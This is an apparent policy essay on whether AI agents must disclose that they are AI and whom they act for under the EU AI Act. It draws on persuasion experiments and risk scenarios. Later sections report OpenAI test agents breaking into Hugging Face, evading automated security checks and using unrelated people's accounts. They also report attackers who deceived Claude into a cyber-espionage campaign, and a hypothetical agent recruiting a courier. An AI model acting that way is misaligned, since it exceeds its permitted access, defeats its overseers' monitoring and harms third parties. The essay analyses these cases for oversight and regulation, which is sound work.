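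The final version covers agents that are merely capable of interacting with people, as well as systems in which several agents work together and only one speaks to a human. It also adds the duty to disclose the principal. The consultation closed on 3 June, so the companies and associations that responded never saw that duty. The Commission credits them and the member states with input into the final text, so one of them may have suggested it.

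### Does Article 50(1) support it?

Article 50(1) requires providers to design their systems so that people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system". It doesn't mention a principal. Even the paragraph in the Commission's guidelines on what the notice must contain refers only to the "artificial, non-human nature" of the other party. A provider threatened with a fine for leaving out the principal's name could cite both texts. It could add that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

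The Commission's best reply would be that European courts consider a law's aims as well as its words. The aims of Article 50 include reducing impersonation and fraud, and helping people decide how far to trust what they are dealing with. The clerk can judge an order better if she knows whose it is. But the aims alone can't show where the duty stops, because she could also judge the order better if she knew how often the agent makes mistakes, and nobody reads Article 50(1) as requiring that.

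Another passage in the Commission's draft rejected notices that mention only the underlying technology, such as "this system uses LLMs", without explaining what the system does or means for the user. AFME's *Consultation Response Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026), from an association of large banks, raised a similar objection, that requiring such an explanation "seems to go beyond Art 50(1)". The Commission kept the passage almost unchanged. The objection applies at least as well to a requirement to name the principal, which is further from the Act's wording.

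Lawyers at Bird & Bird, writing for Conventus Law (2026), noted that the AI Act never uses the word "agent". They said the Commission considered adding rules on agents through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, but decided against it. They described the draft guidelines as "secondary interpretation" of a question that legislators had left open. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry's *Consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations under the AI Act* (DIHK, 2026) also opposed extending the transparency duties, though its complaint was about companies the Act was not meant to cover. Both were commenting on the milder May text.

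Law firms that wrote about the final text mostly relayed the new duty to their clients. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) calls the Commission's interpretation "decisively agentic" and repeats the duty without objection. Gleiss Lutz's *Update on AI transparency in advertising* does the same. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* goes further than the Commission, saying that an agent must disclose whom it acts for and reaffirm this at key steps such as authorisation. The Commission wants the reminders at key steps to go to the person instructing the agent, who already knows whom it acts for.

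These firms are advising companies on what regulators will expect, and none of them argues that a court would agree with the Commission. That may matter little in practice, since Bird & Bird's lawyers expected national authorities to follow the guidelines closely and to have to justify any departure. The Slovenian regulator AKOS already explains Article 50(1) to providers using the same four conditions as the Commission. A cautious company may therefore include the principal's name even if it doubts the law requires it.

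Civil-society groups do not seem to have taken a public position on the sentence. The free-speech objections to identification still apply to it, and more strongly than to names kept on file, because the agent would give the name to everyone it deals with.

### Whose name, and who supplies it?

Article 50(1) puts the duty on the provider, which may never learn whom its agent works for. In the chemical case, the software company sells the agent to the procurement firm and has no dealings with the paint maker. It can still comply, because the Commission is asking for a design. The company could add a field for the principal's name and stop the agent from contacting anyone until someone fills it in. But it can't easily tell whether the name is true, and a user who runs open-source software can remove the field.

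The procurement firm also has to decide which name to enter. The agent is arguably acting for the firm if the firm buys the reagent in its own name and resells it, but for the paint maker if the firm only passes on the paint maker's order. The choice is harder when one agent brings in another. Suppose the procurement firm's agent asks a haulage company's agent to arrange collection, and the haulage company's agent telephones the supplier's warehouse. The caller is acting for the haulage company, but the procurement firm and the paint maker also have an interest in the call. The Commission says its rule covers such arrangements, but doesn't say how many names the caller should give.

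The agent may also fall under the Commission's fallback rule, which applies when a provider can't reliably tell in advance whether its agent will deal directly with people. Many general-purpose agents would fall under this rule. Under it, an agent should "disclose itself as such" wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with someone, which most naturally means disclosing that it is an AI agent. A provider could argue that the rule doesn't require the principal's name.

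The word "person" causes a different problem. The Commission often writes "natural person" when it means a human being, but here it writes only "person", which covers both companies and private individuals. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt from the duties of deployers, but their exemption doesn't extend to the companies that provide their agents. A private user with no duty to identify herself could therefore still have an agent that identifies her.

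A tenant who wants to know whether local landlords accept people on housing benefit can telephone ten of them without giving her name. If she sends an AI agent instead and its provider follows paragraph 31 literally, all ten will learn who she is. The Commission doesn't say whether a first name, a username or "a prospective tenant" would be enough.

Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission cites data protection rules to keep information about users out of the marks on AI-made content. It thus gives more privacy to someone who asks an AI for a picture than to someone who asks an AI to make an enquiry. The difference makes sense when the agent signs a contract, because the other party has to know who will perform it, but not when the agent only asks a question. A narrower rule would require an agent to name its principal only when it commits that principal to something, such as an order,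 a contract or a booking.

Even an accurate name may not be the one the supplier needs. The combined notice names the paint maker, which the supplier should bill, but not the IT contractor, which the supplier needs to call when the agent runs out of control.

### A table for six

A restaurant booking shows what the combined notice adds. An agent phones a restaurant in Lyon, says it is an AI calling for Claire Moreau, and asks for a table for six at eight on Friday.

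The restaurant has learned two useful things, if the agent is telling the truth. The caller is software, so the waiter can ask for written confirmation in case it misheard him. The table is for Claire Moreau, so he has a name for the book and someone to ask for if the party is late. He still can't tell:

- whether Claire Moreau exists, or which Claire Moreau she is
- whether she asked for the table, or someone else is using her name
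- whether she authorised the agent to accept a charge of €30 a head if nobody turns up
- whether the agent has booked three other restaurants for the same hour
- which company provides the agent, and who could stop it if it rang back forty times.

Restaurants have always had most of these problems with human callers. They handle such problems by asking for a telephone number or a card, and a card protects the restaurant better than a name does. The principal's name is only a convenience for a booking like this, but a supplier selling twenty kilograms of reagent would want proof of the principal's identity.

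The Commission suggests in a footnote that proof could come from EU digital identity wallets. These could hold electronic attestations, which are signed digital statements that software can check, to verify an agent's "identity, attributes, and authorisations". The Commission also mentions European Business Wallets, which it proposed in November 2025 and which would let companies manage digitally who may represent them. The May draft had an almost identical footnote, so the Commission was considering how to verify agents before it asked them to disclose their principals.

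The Commission doesn't describe the procedure, but for Claire Moreau it might go like this:

1. She uses her wallet to issue an attestation to her agent. It states that the agent may book restaurant tables for her until Sunday and may accept charges of up to €200.
2. The agent books through the restaurant's website, because it can't show an attestation to a waiter over the telephone.
3. The website checks the signature, the expiry date and the limit, and confirms the table.

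The restaurant would then know that she exists, that she authorised the booking and that the agent may accept the €180 charge for six people. It still wouldn't know about the other three tables or how to stop the agent. It would also need software to read attestations, which a small restaurant is unlikely to buy for a few bookings.

Supporters of the wallets have asked for less than a legal duty. *Trusted Identities for AI Agents* (2026), by WE BUILD, a consortium working on the wallets, argues that the wallets extend naturally to AI agents. It recommends that the EU draw up a strategy, put testing and pilots first, and regulate "only where strictly necessary". Paragraph 31 reverses this order because it calls for the name before there is an established way to check it.

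### Four mistakes

The Commission combined the two duties deliberately. Elsewhere people confuse them, usually because a word or label seems to convey more than it does.

#### Reading "identity" as a person's identity

According to Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026), an AI system that interacts with people "must identify itself as AI". An agent can do this by saying "I am an AI", without naming anyone. California's bot law similarly uses "artificial identity" to mean that an account is a bot. William Fry writes that Article 50 will determine how chatbots and agents "identify themselves", a phrase that has to cover both a chatbot's AI notice and an agent's duty to disclose its principal.

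Even a chatbot's name may reveal only that it is an AI, and not who runs it. Gleiss Lutz suggests that calling an online customer service representative "Robot Buddy" could be enough to satisfy Article 50(1), although the firm isn't sure that regulators will agree.

The Commission uses "identity" in both senses. It gives agents that disclose their "AI identity" as an example of telling people they are dealing with an AI. But in the footnote to that example, the one about wallets, an agent's identity distinguishes it from other agents and comes with authorisations. A reader who misses the change in meaning could conclude that every AI notice has to include a credential.

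#### Expecting one identifier to answer every question

Chan and colleagues say an agent identifier shows "whether and which" agents are involved. The phrase is accurate but combines AI disclosure ("whether") with telling agents apart ("which"). Neither identifies the agent's owner unless the identifier leads to a record of the owner.

The confusion also works in the other direction. The Commission lists identifiers and credentials among the ways to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. A banner that reads "You are interacting with an AI system" meets the same duty but contains no identifier, so even if everyone complied with Article 50(1), investigators might be unable to tell any agent from another. A clerk who sees only an identifier such as "ordermate:48213" may take it for an order number and not realize that they are dealing with an AI.

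#### Taking the toolmaker for the author

The Commission writes that marks on AI-made content should help people to distinguish it from other content and "to verify its origin". Someone who finds a fake recording of her own voice would take "origin" to mean the person who made it. The mark may name the software company, but not the user. DLA Piper's comparison with silver hallmarks encourages the same misunderstanding, because the initials on a spoon identify the silversmith who made it, while a company's name in an AI label identifies only the maker of the software.

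The mistake can harm both the company and the victim. A newspaper might report that the company "made" a fake that a customer ordered, and the victim might stop looking for the customer once she has the company's name. She would do better to treat the company as a witness and promptly ask it to preserve its records.

#### Citing a disclosure law as if it made someone answerable

Assembly Member Wilson used the phrase "who—or what", but her California bill covered only the "what". If it had passed, a voter could have learned that a bot was posting false claims about a candidate without finding out whom to complain about.

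European companies now have more excuse for making the same mistake. William Fry's summary describes the duty to disclose the principal directly after Article 50(1), several paragraphs after warning that the guidelines are non-binding. A company lawyer who reads only the passage on Article 50(1) could conclude that the AI Act already makes every agent traceable to someone, although the binding text does not require anyone to be named.

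A disclosed agent may also be acting illegally. The Commission warns that complying with Article 50 doesn't make the use of an AI system lawful, and that other duties, such as those under consumer protection law, still apply. If the reagent order turns out to be fraudulent, then to hold someone responsible the supplier will need contract or criminal law and evidence of who that person is. An honest notice would supply some of that evidence only if it identified the principal.

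### Four questions to ask of any rule

Four questions distinguish the duties, whatever a rule calls them: what someone must reveal, about whom, to whom, and who checks that it is true. The table applies these questions to rules from several fields.

| Rule | What? | About whom or what? | To whom? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Article 50(1), binding text** | That it is an AI | The system | People who deal with it | Regulators can test the product |
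| **Paragraph 31 of the guidelines** | That it is an AI, and whom it acts for | The system and its principal | People who deal with it | Nobody specified; a wallet is optional |
| **California's bot law** | That it is a bot | The account | People it would otherwise deceive over a sale or vote | No enforcer named |
| **US rule on artificial-voice calls** | A name and telephone number | Whoever is responsible for the call | The person called | The FCC, usually after the call |
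| **US drone rule** | An identifier and location | The drone and, through a register, its owner | Anyone in range; the name only to the FAA and police | The FAA, against its register |
| **China's hidden content label** | AI status and company codes | The AI company and the platform | Anyone who opens the metadata | Platforms, when users upload the file |

Asking "to whom?" shows that a rule can identify someone without making the name public, as the drone rule does. Asking "about whom?" reveals when a toolmaker has been confused with a user. A proposal that "AI agents must identify themselves" leaves "what?" unanswered, because it could mean a banner, a serial number or a passport check.

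Paragraph 31 answers the first three questions reasonably well, despite the doubts about which principal to name, but it is weak on the fourth. The paint maker's agent will give the paint maker's name, but a fraudster's agent can give the same name, and the clerk will see the same line of text in both emails. If the supplier requires a signed attestation before it ships reagents, the fraudster has to get hold of the paint maker's wallet as well as its name.

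## Does knowing it is an AI change what people do?

A notice at the end of an email protects the clerk at the chemical supplier only if she acts differently after reading it. Whether people do seems to depend on what they are deciding. In experiments, people who learned they were dealing with a bot bought much less from it and cooperated less with it. But AI changed people's political opinions by about the same amount whether or not they were told it was AI.

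### Buying and cooperating

The largest effect comes from a study of sales calls. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a call from either a chatbot or a human. The customers belonged to a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a press release from the study's publisher, INFORMS. Chatbots that did not disclose what they were sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation that the caller was a chatbot reduced purchases by more than 79.7%.

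Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Purchases fell less if the bot disclosed later or if the customer had experience with AI. Late disclosure would not satisfy Article 50(1), which requires the notice by the first interaction. Far more customers have used AI now, so they might react less strongly today, but a 2019 study can't show by how much.

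Sales figures also don't show whether the notice helped the customers. Some may have avoided a product they didn't need, while others may have turned down a good one because they disliked talking to a machine.

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) found a similar reluctance in a game. The researchers paired 698 people with either a bot or another person for at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but each can gain by defecting while the other cooperates. The researchers told about half the players truthfully whether their partner was a bot or a person, and told the rest the opposite. This let them separate the effect of what players were told from the effect of how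 the partner played.

People cooperated more with bots they took for human than with humans. When they knew their partner was a bot, cooperation fell by about ten percentage points, which eliminated the bots' advantage. People also cooperated less with human partners labelled as bots. The researchers told another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot as a human, but this made essentially no difference. Players who cooperated more with bots tended to earn more, so distrusting bots may have cost players money.

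If the clerk reacts the same way, she will be warier of an order that ends "I am an AI". But the paint maker's honest order and a poisoner's order carry the same notice, so she will be equally wary of both.

### Changing people's minds

Notices have had much less effect on political persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

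Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this increase by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval -1.73 to 1.96), so it is unlikely to have reduced persuasion by more than about two points. Among older people, however, support rose about three points less with the AI label than with the human label.

A notice made no more difference in conversation. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 5,198 people, some of whom chatted with a bot that argued for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. The bot presented itself as human to one group and as an AI to another. Together, these groups moved 0.363 points towards the bot's position on a five-point scale, compared with people who had watched an unrelated video.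 The difference between the two groups was 0.00 points immediately afterwards and 0.018 points five weeks later. This is weaker evidence if many participants didn't believe the bot's claim to be human.

Some earlier studies did find that people rate messages lower when told an AI wrote them. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. In another, people liked vaccine messages less when they were labelled as coming from an AI instead of a health authority. These studies asked people to rate the messages, whereas the two experiments above measured people's views on the policies. Chen and colleagues note that how persuasive people find a message rarely matches how much it changes their views. Someone can therefore think less of a message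 because an AI wrote it and still be persuaded by it.

### Why a notice affects sales more than arguments

A customer has to rely on the seller to describe the product honestly, and a player in the cooperation game has to guess what their partner will do next, so it matters to both who the other party is. An argument's effect depends more on its content, which is the same whoever wrote it.

Research on what makes AI persuasive supports this explanation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models try to persuade British adults on 707 political issues. Nearly 77,000 people took part, after reading a consent form that said they might talk to an AI. The bots that made the most checkable factual claims were generally the most persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling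 people that the speaker is an AI doesn't reduce the number of claims they hear.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with elite competitive debaters without telling people which they were talking to. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. The researchers then coached the debaters and limited the AI to human writing speed and message length. These limits cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage disappeared.

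However, people were bad at judging whether the content was true. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied, so even someone who ignores the speaker and considers only the argument may be misled.

A notice may also change little because people already know they are talking to a machine. This is probably true of many chatbots, but it doesn't explain the result of Gallegos and colleagues. Only 31% of the people who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, and 89% of those who saw the human label believed it. Both groups were persuaded about as much as the people who knew an AI had written the message.

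### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

A notice can have a larger effect if it warns people that an AI may be trying to persuade them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this in the week before Article 50(1) took effect. They had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies, and told all of them that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The groups differed only in the notice they saw:

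- **No notice.** Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale.
- **An AI notice.** A card before the chat and a banner during it told people that they were talking to an AI. Support rose by 13.1 points.
- **An AI notice with the bot's aim.** The card also said which position the bot would argue for, quoted its instructions and revealed that it had orders to hide its aim. Support rose by 6.3 points.

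Almost everyone in all three groups knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no notice falsely remembered seeing one. The simple AI notice therefore gave people little new information. The longer notice halved the bot's effect and made people more willing to punish the campaign behind it. But it combined several pieces of information, and learning that the bot had orders to hide something might have been enough to make people wary.

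A more general warning may work about as well. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with the AI, some participants read a short warning that AI models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%).

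In the second experiment, another group also learned which side their bot would argue for. This extra information made no significant difference. The general warning reduced persuasion by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5, although the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a moderate gap. If the general warning works as well, regulators could require one standard sentence in every AI notice instead of relying on each campaign to report its aims honestly.

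Halving an AI's influence is not always an improvement, because people on their guard may also dismiss true claims. Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in general trust in AI, but they leave the effect of warnings on helpful persuasion to future research.

Warnings also don't fully protect people from influence. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, had bots argue for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but a conversation of about six minutes still moved some Americans by nearly four points, according to Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*. The study had no comparison group of people who didn't know this, so it can't show how much further participants would have moved without knowing.

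A warning about a commercial interest had less effect in an online shop. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an e-book and secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. People using an ordinary search page picked a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, compared with 61.2% for people using a chatbot instructed to promote those books. When the researchers told people in advance that the bot would promote some books, and labelled those books "Sponsored", the rate was still 55.5%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

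The shoppers may not have minded, since a sponsored book can still be a good read. Many also seem not to have connected the label with the chatbot's advice. When the researchers asked which books the chatbot had favoured, people who had seen the labels scored only 35% on average.

All of these experiments tested a notice in a single session. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their longer notice may lose its effect as people get used to it, and the European Commission has a similar concern about banners. The influence of a single conversation also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from their 2026 study again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign that wanted a lasting effect might therefore have to talk to people repeatedly, and they might stop reading the notice.

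### Telling people who is behind the AI

None of these notices named the person or organisation the AI was working for. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr attributed the bot to the same unnamed campaign in every group, and the "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop didn't identify a sponsor.

In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate a chatbot about government surveillance or social media. Half read that an American company had developed it and half that a Chinese company had, although everyone talked to the same OpenAI model. Before the conversation, people trusted the intentions of the supposedly Chinese bot less, but it changed their attitudes about as much as the supposedly American one did.

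This is some evidence that labeling a chatbot as foreign does little to make its arguments less persuasive. But a developer's nationality is different from the identity of the principal. Someone who doesn't care that a Chinese company built a chatbot might still react strongly to learning that the Chinese government had sent it to argue for surveillance. The experiment also had no group that was told only that the bot was an AI.

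No known experiment compares an AI notice alone with one that also names who is behind the AI. Adding the name could change how people respond because it can reveal a motive, as when a bot that plays down the risks of smoking turns out to be run by a tobacco company. But the name may add little for people who have already had a general warning about persuasion.

A useful experiment would send five groups the same messages from the same agent. The first group would get no notice, the second only the AI notice, the third only the principal's name, and the fourth both. The fifth would get the AI notice with the general warning, to test whether naming the principal adds anything beyond a standard warning. The named principals should include a familiar company, an unknown one, a political campaign and a foreign government.

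The agent should also do more than argue, and could ask people to approve an order or make a payment. Some requests would be genuine and others would come from a fraudster using a real company's name. The researchers could then see whether people refused more of the fraudulent requests but no more of the genuine ones, and whether anyone contacted the named company to check. Some people should deal with the agent by telephone, since the 2019 sales calls are the only spoken test described here. All participants should return several times over a few weeks, to show whether the notices lose their effect.

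The experiment would need to be large. With about 500 people in each group, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could estimate the effect of the AI notice to within about two points either way. Halving that uncertainty takes four times as many people, so a margin of one point would require about 2,000 in each group.

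## Which catastrophic-risk goals does each duty serve?

Studies of sales calls and opinion surveys show how customers and voters react to a notice, but not whether a notice would help prevent mass casualties. That depends on what people need to know at the time. Someone an agent is recruiting for an attack needs a warning. A company with an agent loose in its servers needs to reach whoever can switch it off, and can learn that person's name later.

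The table covers seven goals. "Disclosure" here includes a simple flag telling an online service that it is dealing with an AI, although Article 50(1) requires notices only to people.

| Goal | Disclosure supplies | Identification supplies | Neither supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning someone an AI is manipulating or recruiting** | The fact that the friendly contact is a machine | A name to check | What the job is for |
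| **Stopping an agent in mid-action** | A reason to slow or block it | Someone to call | A working off switch and a person willing to use it |
| **Linking separate incidents to one source** | Only that AI took part in each | A shared account, owner or agent identifier | Victims and companies comparing evidence |
| **Deterrence and liability** | A possible offence of hiding the AI | A defendant | Proof of fault, and money to pay for the harm |
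| **Withdrawing every agent built on a faulty model** | Nothing useful | People to notify | The model version behind each agent, and control over downloaded copies |
| **Cutting off an AI that answers to nobody** | A reason to ask who owns it | A warning sign, when no owner can be shown | Banks and cloud companies that refuse to serve it |
| **Counting agents in critical sectors** | A count of contacts with AI | A count of separate agents or owners | How many of them depend on the same model |

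### Warning someone the AI is recruiting

Suppose the agent that ordered twenty kilograms of reagent also has to move it from the self-storage site. It signs its messages "Daniel" and chats with a courier for a week about football and the courier's rent, then offers him €400 to take the drum of reagent across town.

If the agent has to disclose that it is an AI, the courier learns that he hasn't befriended a person. In the experiments on persuasion, such a notice barely affected how much people's opinions changed, but in other studies people bought less from bots and cooperated less with them. Taking a job is more like cooperating than weighing an argument, because the courier has to trust that Daniel will pay and that the drum contains what Daniel says. The notice may therefore put him off, although a courier who badly needs €400 may take the job anyway.

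A name helps the courier only if he checks it. If Daniel claims to work for the paint maker, the courier can ring the company and find out that this is false. If he doesn't, the company's familiar name makes the job look more respectable than an anonymous offer would.

Neither duty requires anyone to tell him what the reagent is for, which is what he most needs to know. The closest substitute is a standard warning that an AI may be hiding its purpose, similar to the one that roughly halved persuasion in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. A laboratory could also forbid employees to release dangerous materials at an AI's request until a colleague has confirmed the request by telephone. That rule needs only the AI notice, but it fails if the agent omits the notice, so a careful laboratory would require the call no matter who was asking.

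### Hugging Face knew what before it knew who

In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face learned that its attacker was an AI several days before it learned whose AI it was. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, together with the two companies' announcements, gives the following sequence:

- **11 to 13 July.** The agents gained access to parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's services.
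- **16 July.** In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company announced that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked it and that it did not know which model was involved.
- **17 July.** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this a day earlier.
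- **19 July.** A security alert led OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems. It began stopping the test but saw no connection with Hugging Face.
- **20 July.** The two companies found the connection.
- **21 July.** OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible.

The connection came about almost by accident. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another service, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. Its own investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers. The companies made the connection by comparing the evidence each held, and needed no agent ID, register or court order.

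Hugging Face had also received no notice that it was facing an AI. Its staff worked that out from the attacker's behaviour, and used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. By 16 July, still without knowing who was responsible, they had closed the weaknesses that let the attacker in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the affected credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement.

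Hugging Face did not know where to look for the culprit, however. It thought the model might be a hosted one that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safeguards, or a downloaded one without restrictions. It noticed that the software resembled a security research tool, but did not publicly suggest that the agents had come from another AI company's test.

#### What the name changed

The intrusion had been over for a week when Hugging Face learned that OpenAI was responsible. That was too late to help stop it, but the identification helped OpenAI understand how far its agents had gone. The company had already begun stopping the test on 19 July because of the activity in its own systems. On 20 July it blocked the test from running and reduced its research systems' network access. Five days later it stopped training and running the experimental model that had done most of the damage, along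 with models derived from it.

OpenAI also found that the agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the incident, and it promised to notify the services' owners. Hugging Face probably could not have warned all of those owners using only its own records.

Identifying a user can allow a provider to relax its limits as well as tighten them. When Hugging Face's analysts first tried to study the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked them. The analysts had to use a downloaded model instead. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders access to models with fewer restrictions.

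### Would an ID scheme have shortened the gap?

An agent ID would probably not have helped, at least in the form researchers have proposed, in which the company running an agent attaches the ID to what the agent sends. OpenAI did not intend these agents to deal with outside services, so it had no reason to give them IDs for outsiders to read. A law could require IDs even in closed tests, but an agent that gets around the controls meant to contain it may also get around the software that attaches its ID.

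METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, independently investigated the agents' behaviour and found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. An ID check would have been another automated check, which the agents might also have evaded. Account names could also have misled Hugging Face, because the agents did some of their work through accounts belonging to people unconnected with the test.

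The protocol that Chocron and colleagues propose suits this case better because the company hosting the model searches its own logs, so the agent doesn't have to identify itself. But Hugging Face would have had to know which company to ask. Even direct contact between the right two companies didn't immediately reveal the connection. OpenAI first got in touch as a possible victim, three days before anyone saw the link.

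A shared service for such queries might have worked. Hugging Face could have sent every large AI company coded fingerprints of the stolen credentials, which would let each company search its own files for a match without learning the credentials. Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week that began on 13 July, so a prompt match could have alerted OpenAI up to a week earlier. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it might have protected OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents kept attacking OpenAI's networks until 19 July.

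An ID only identifies people, who must then decide whether to act. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to a run of the same test and decided they did not need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) argued that if OpenAI really did not know what its agents were doing, this cast doubt on its ability to monitor them.

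OpenAI is now building software to end a test if the staff on call don't answer an alert quickly. It also estimates, with hindsight, that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If that estimate is right, monitoring could have prevented the intrusion, while an ID could at best have explained it afterward.

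If the chemical supplier needs to stop an agent, an emergency number that reaches the IT contractor at any hour would therefore be more useful than the paint maker's registered address.

### What a provider's account records can do

The people behind an attack may also be the provider's own customers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent, in mid-September 2025. AI did 80% to 90% of the work in the campaign, which targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded against a small number of them.

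Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but its announcement named no individuals. Anthropic could cut off the group's access by closing the accounts, without needing its members' names.

The case is good evidence that a provider can link incidents that victims see as unrelated. Anthropic could see the accounts behind attacks on many targets, each of which knew only what happened on its own systems. OpenAI had no customer account to trace in July 2026, because its own staff were running the test.

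An AI notice would have done little for the targets, since the agents were mostly searching computers, not talking to people. A rule requiring agents to name their principal might have misled investigators. The attackers had told Claude that it was working for a legitimate cybersecurity firm, so an agent that repeated what it had been told would have named the wrong principal.

Anthropic could also see only how people used its own models. A group that loses its accounts can open others, move to a competitor or download a model that requires no account. Chan and colleagues note in their paper on visibility that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission has dealt with a similar problem among human traders by collecting identifying information about large traders, so that it can combine data from their different accounts and brokers. An equivalent for AI would have to match customers across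 competing companies and would carry the privacy risks of any central register.

### Deterrence and liability

A court needs a defendant, and telling people they face an AI doesn't identify one. Hugging Face had a possible defendant once OpenAI came forward, but that did not settle whether anyone should be punished. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement, and that the incident would likely raise questions about liability.

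To answer those questions, a court would have to know what OpenAI's engineers asked for and what the agents did without being asked. The Next Web reported that Delangue wants the law to make companies publish records of both. The article also noted that under the EU's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk must promptly tell the AI Office about serious incidents. But a provider can't report an incident it doesn't know it caused, and OpenAI didn't know it had caused this one until 20 July.

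Identification deters people only if they expect to be found and have something to lose. OpenAI has a reputation to protect, and after the incident it delayed some of its most advanced training runs and tightened its security. A state-sponsored group has less to fear from a foreign court. Lawsuits also deter less when the possible harm is very large. A company with $50 million in assets can lose only $50 million, whether its agent does $50 million or $1 billion of damage, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives it no reason to guard more carefully against the larger harm.

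A disclosure duty can help here by making concealment an offence. If Daniel turned out to be software, prosecutors could charge whoever had hidden this from the courier without having to prove a plot to poison anyone, just as the police can stop a car with false number plates without proving where the driver was going or why.

Existing laws do this only in part. California's bot law covers only deception meant to influence sales or votes, and Article 50(1) puts its duty on the provider, so it does not clearly reach a private user who removes the notice. Prosecutors would also have to identify who hid the AI before charging anyone.

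In their paper on visibility, Chan and colleagues suggest a milder incentive for people who run their own agents. When deciding how far an owner is liable, courts could consider whether the owner used measures such as agent identifiers. This would give careful owners a reason to make their agents traceable, but it would give little incentive to someone planning an attack.

### Withdrawing a faulty model

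Suppose a model company discovers that one version of its model sometimes treats a cancellation as a new order. The paint maker's purchasing agent would then buy too much reagent. The same fault in agents that dispatch ambulances or help run a power grid could kill people, and it could appear in all of these agents at once because they share the model.

If a version of an AI model is faulty, its developer needs to know which agents run on it, just as a car maker needs to know which cars have faulty brakes before it can recall them. A notice that someone is dealing with an AI doesn't reveal the version, and neither does the name of the business behind the agent. California requires AI-generated images, video and audio to carry the name and version of the system that made them, but it has no such rule for orders or bookings made by agents.

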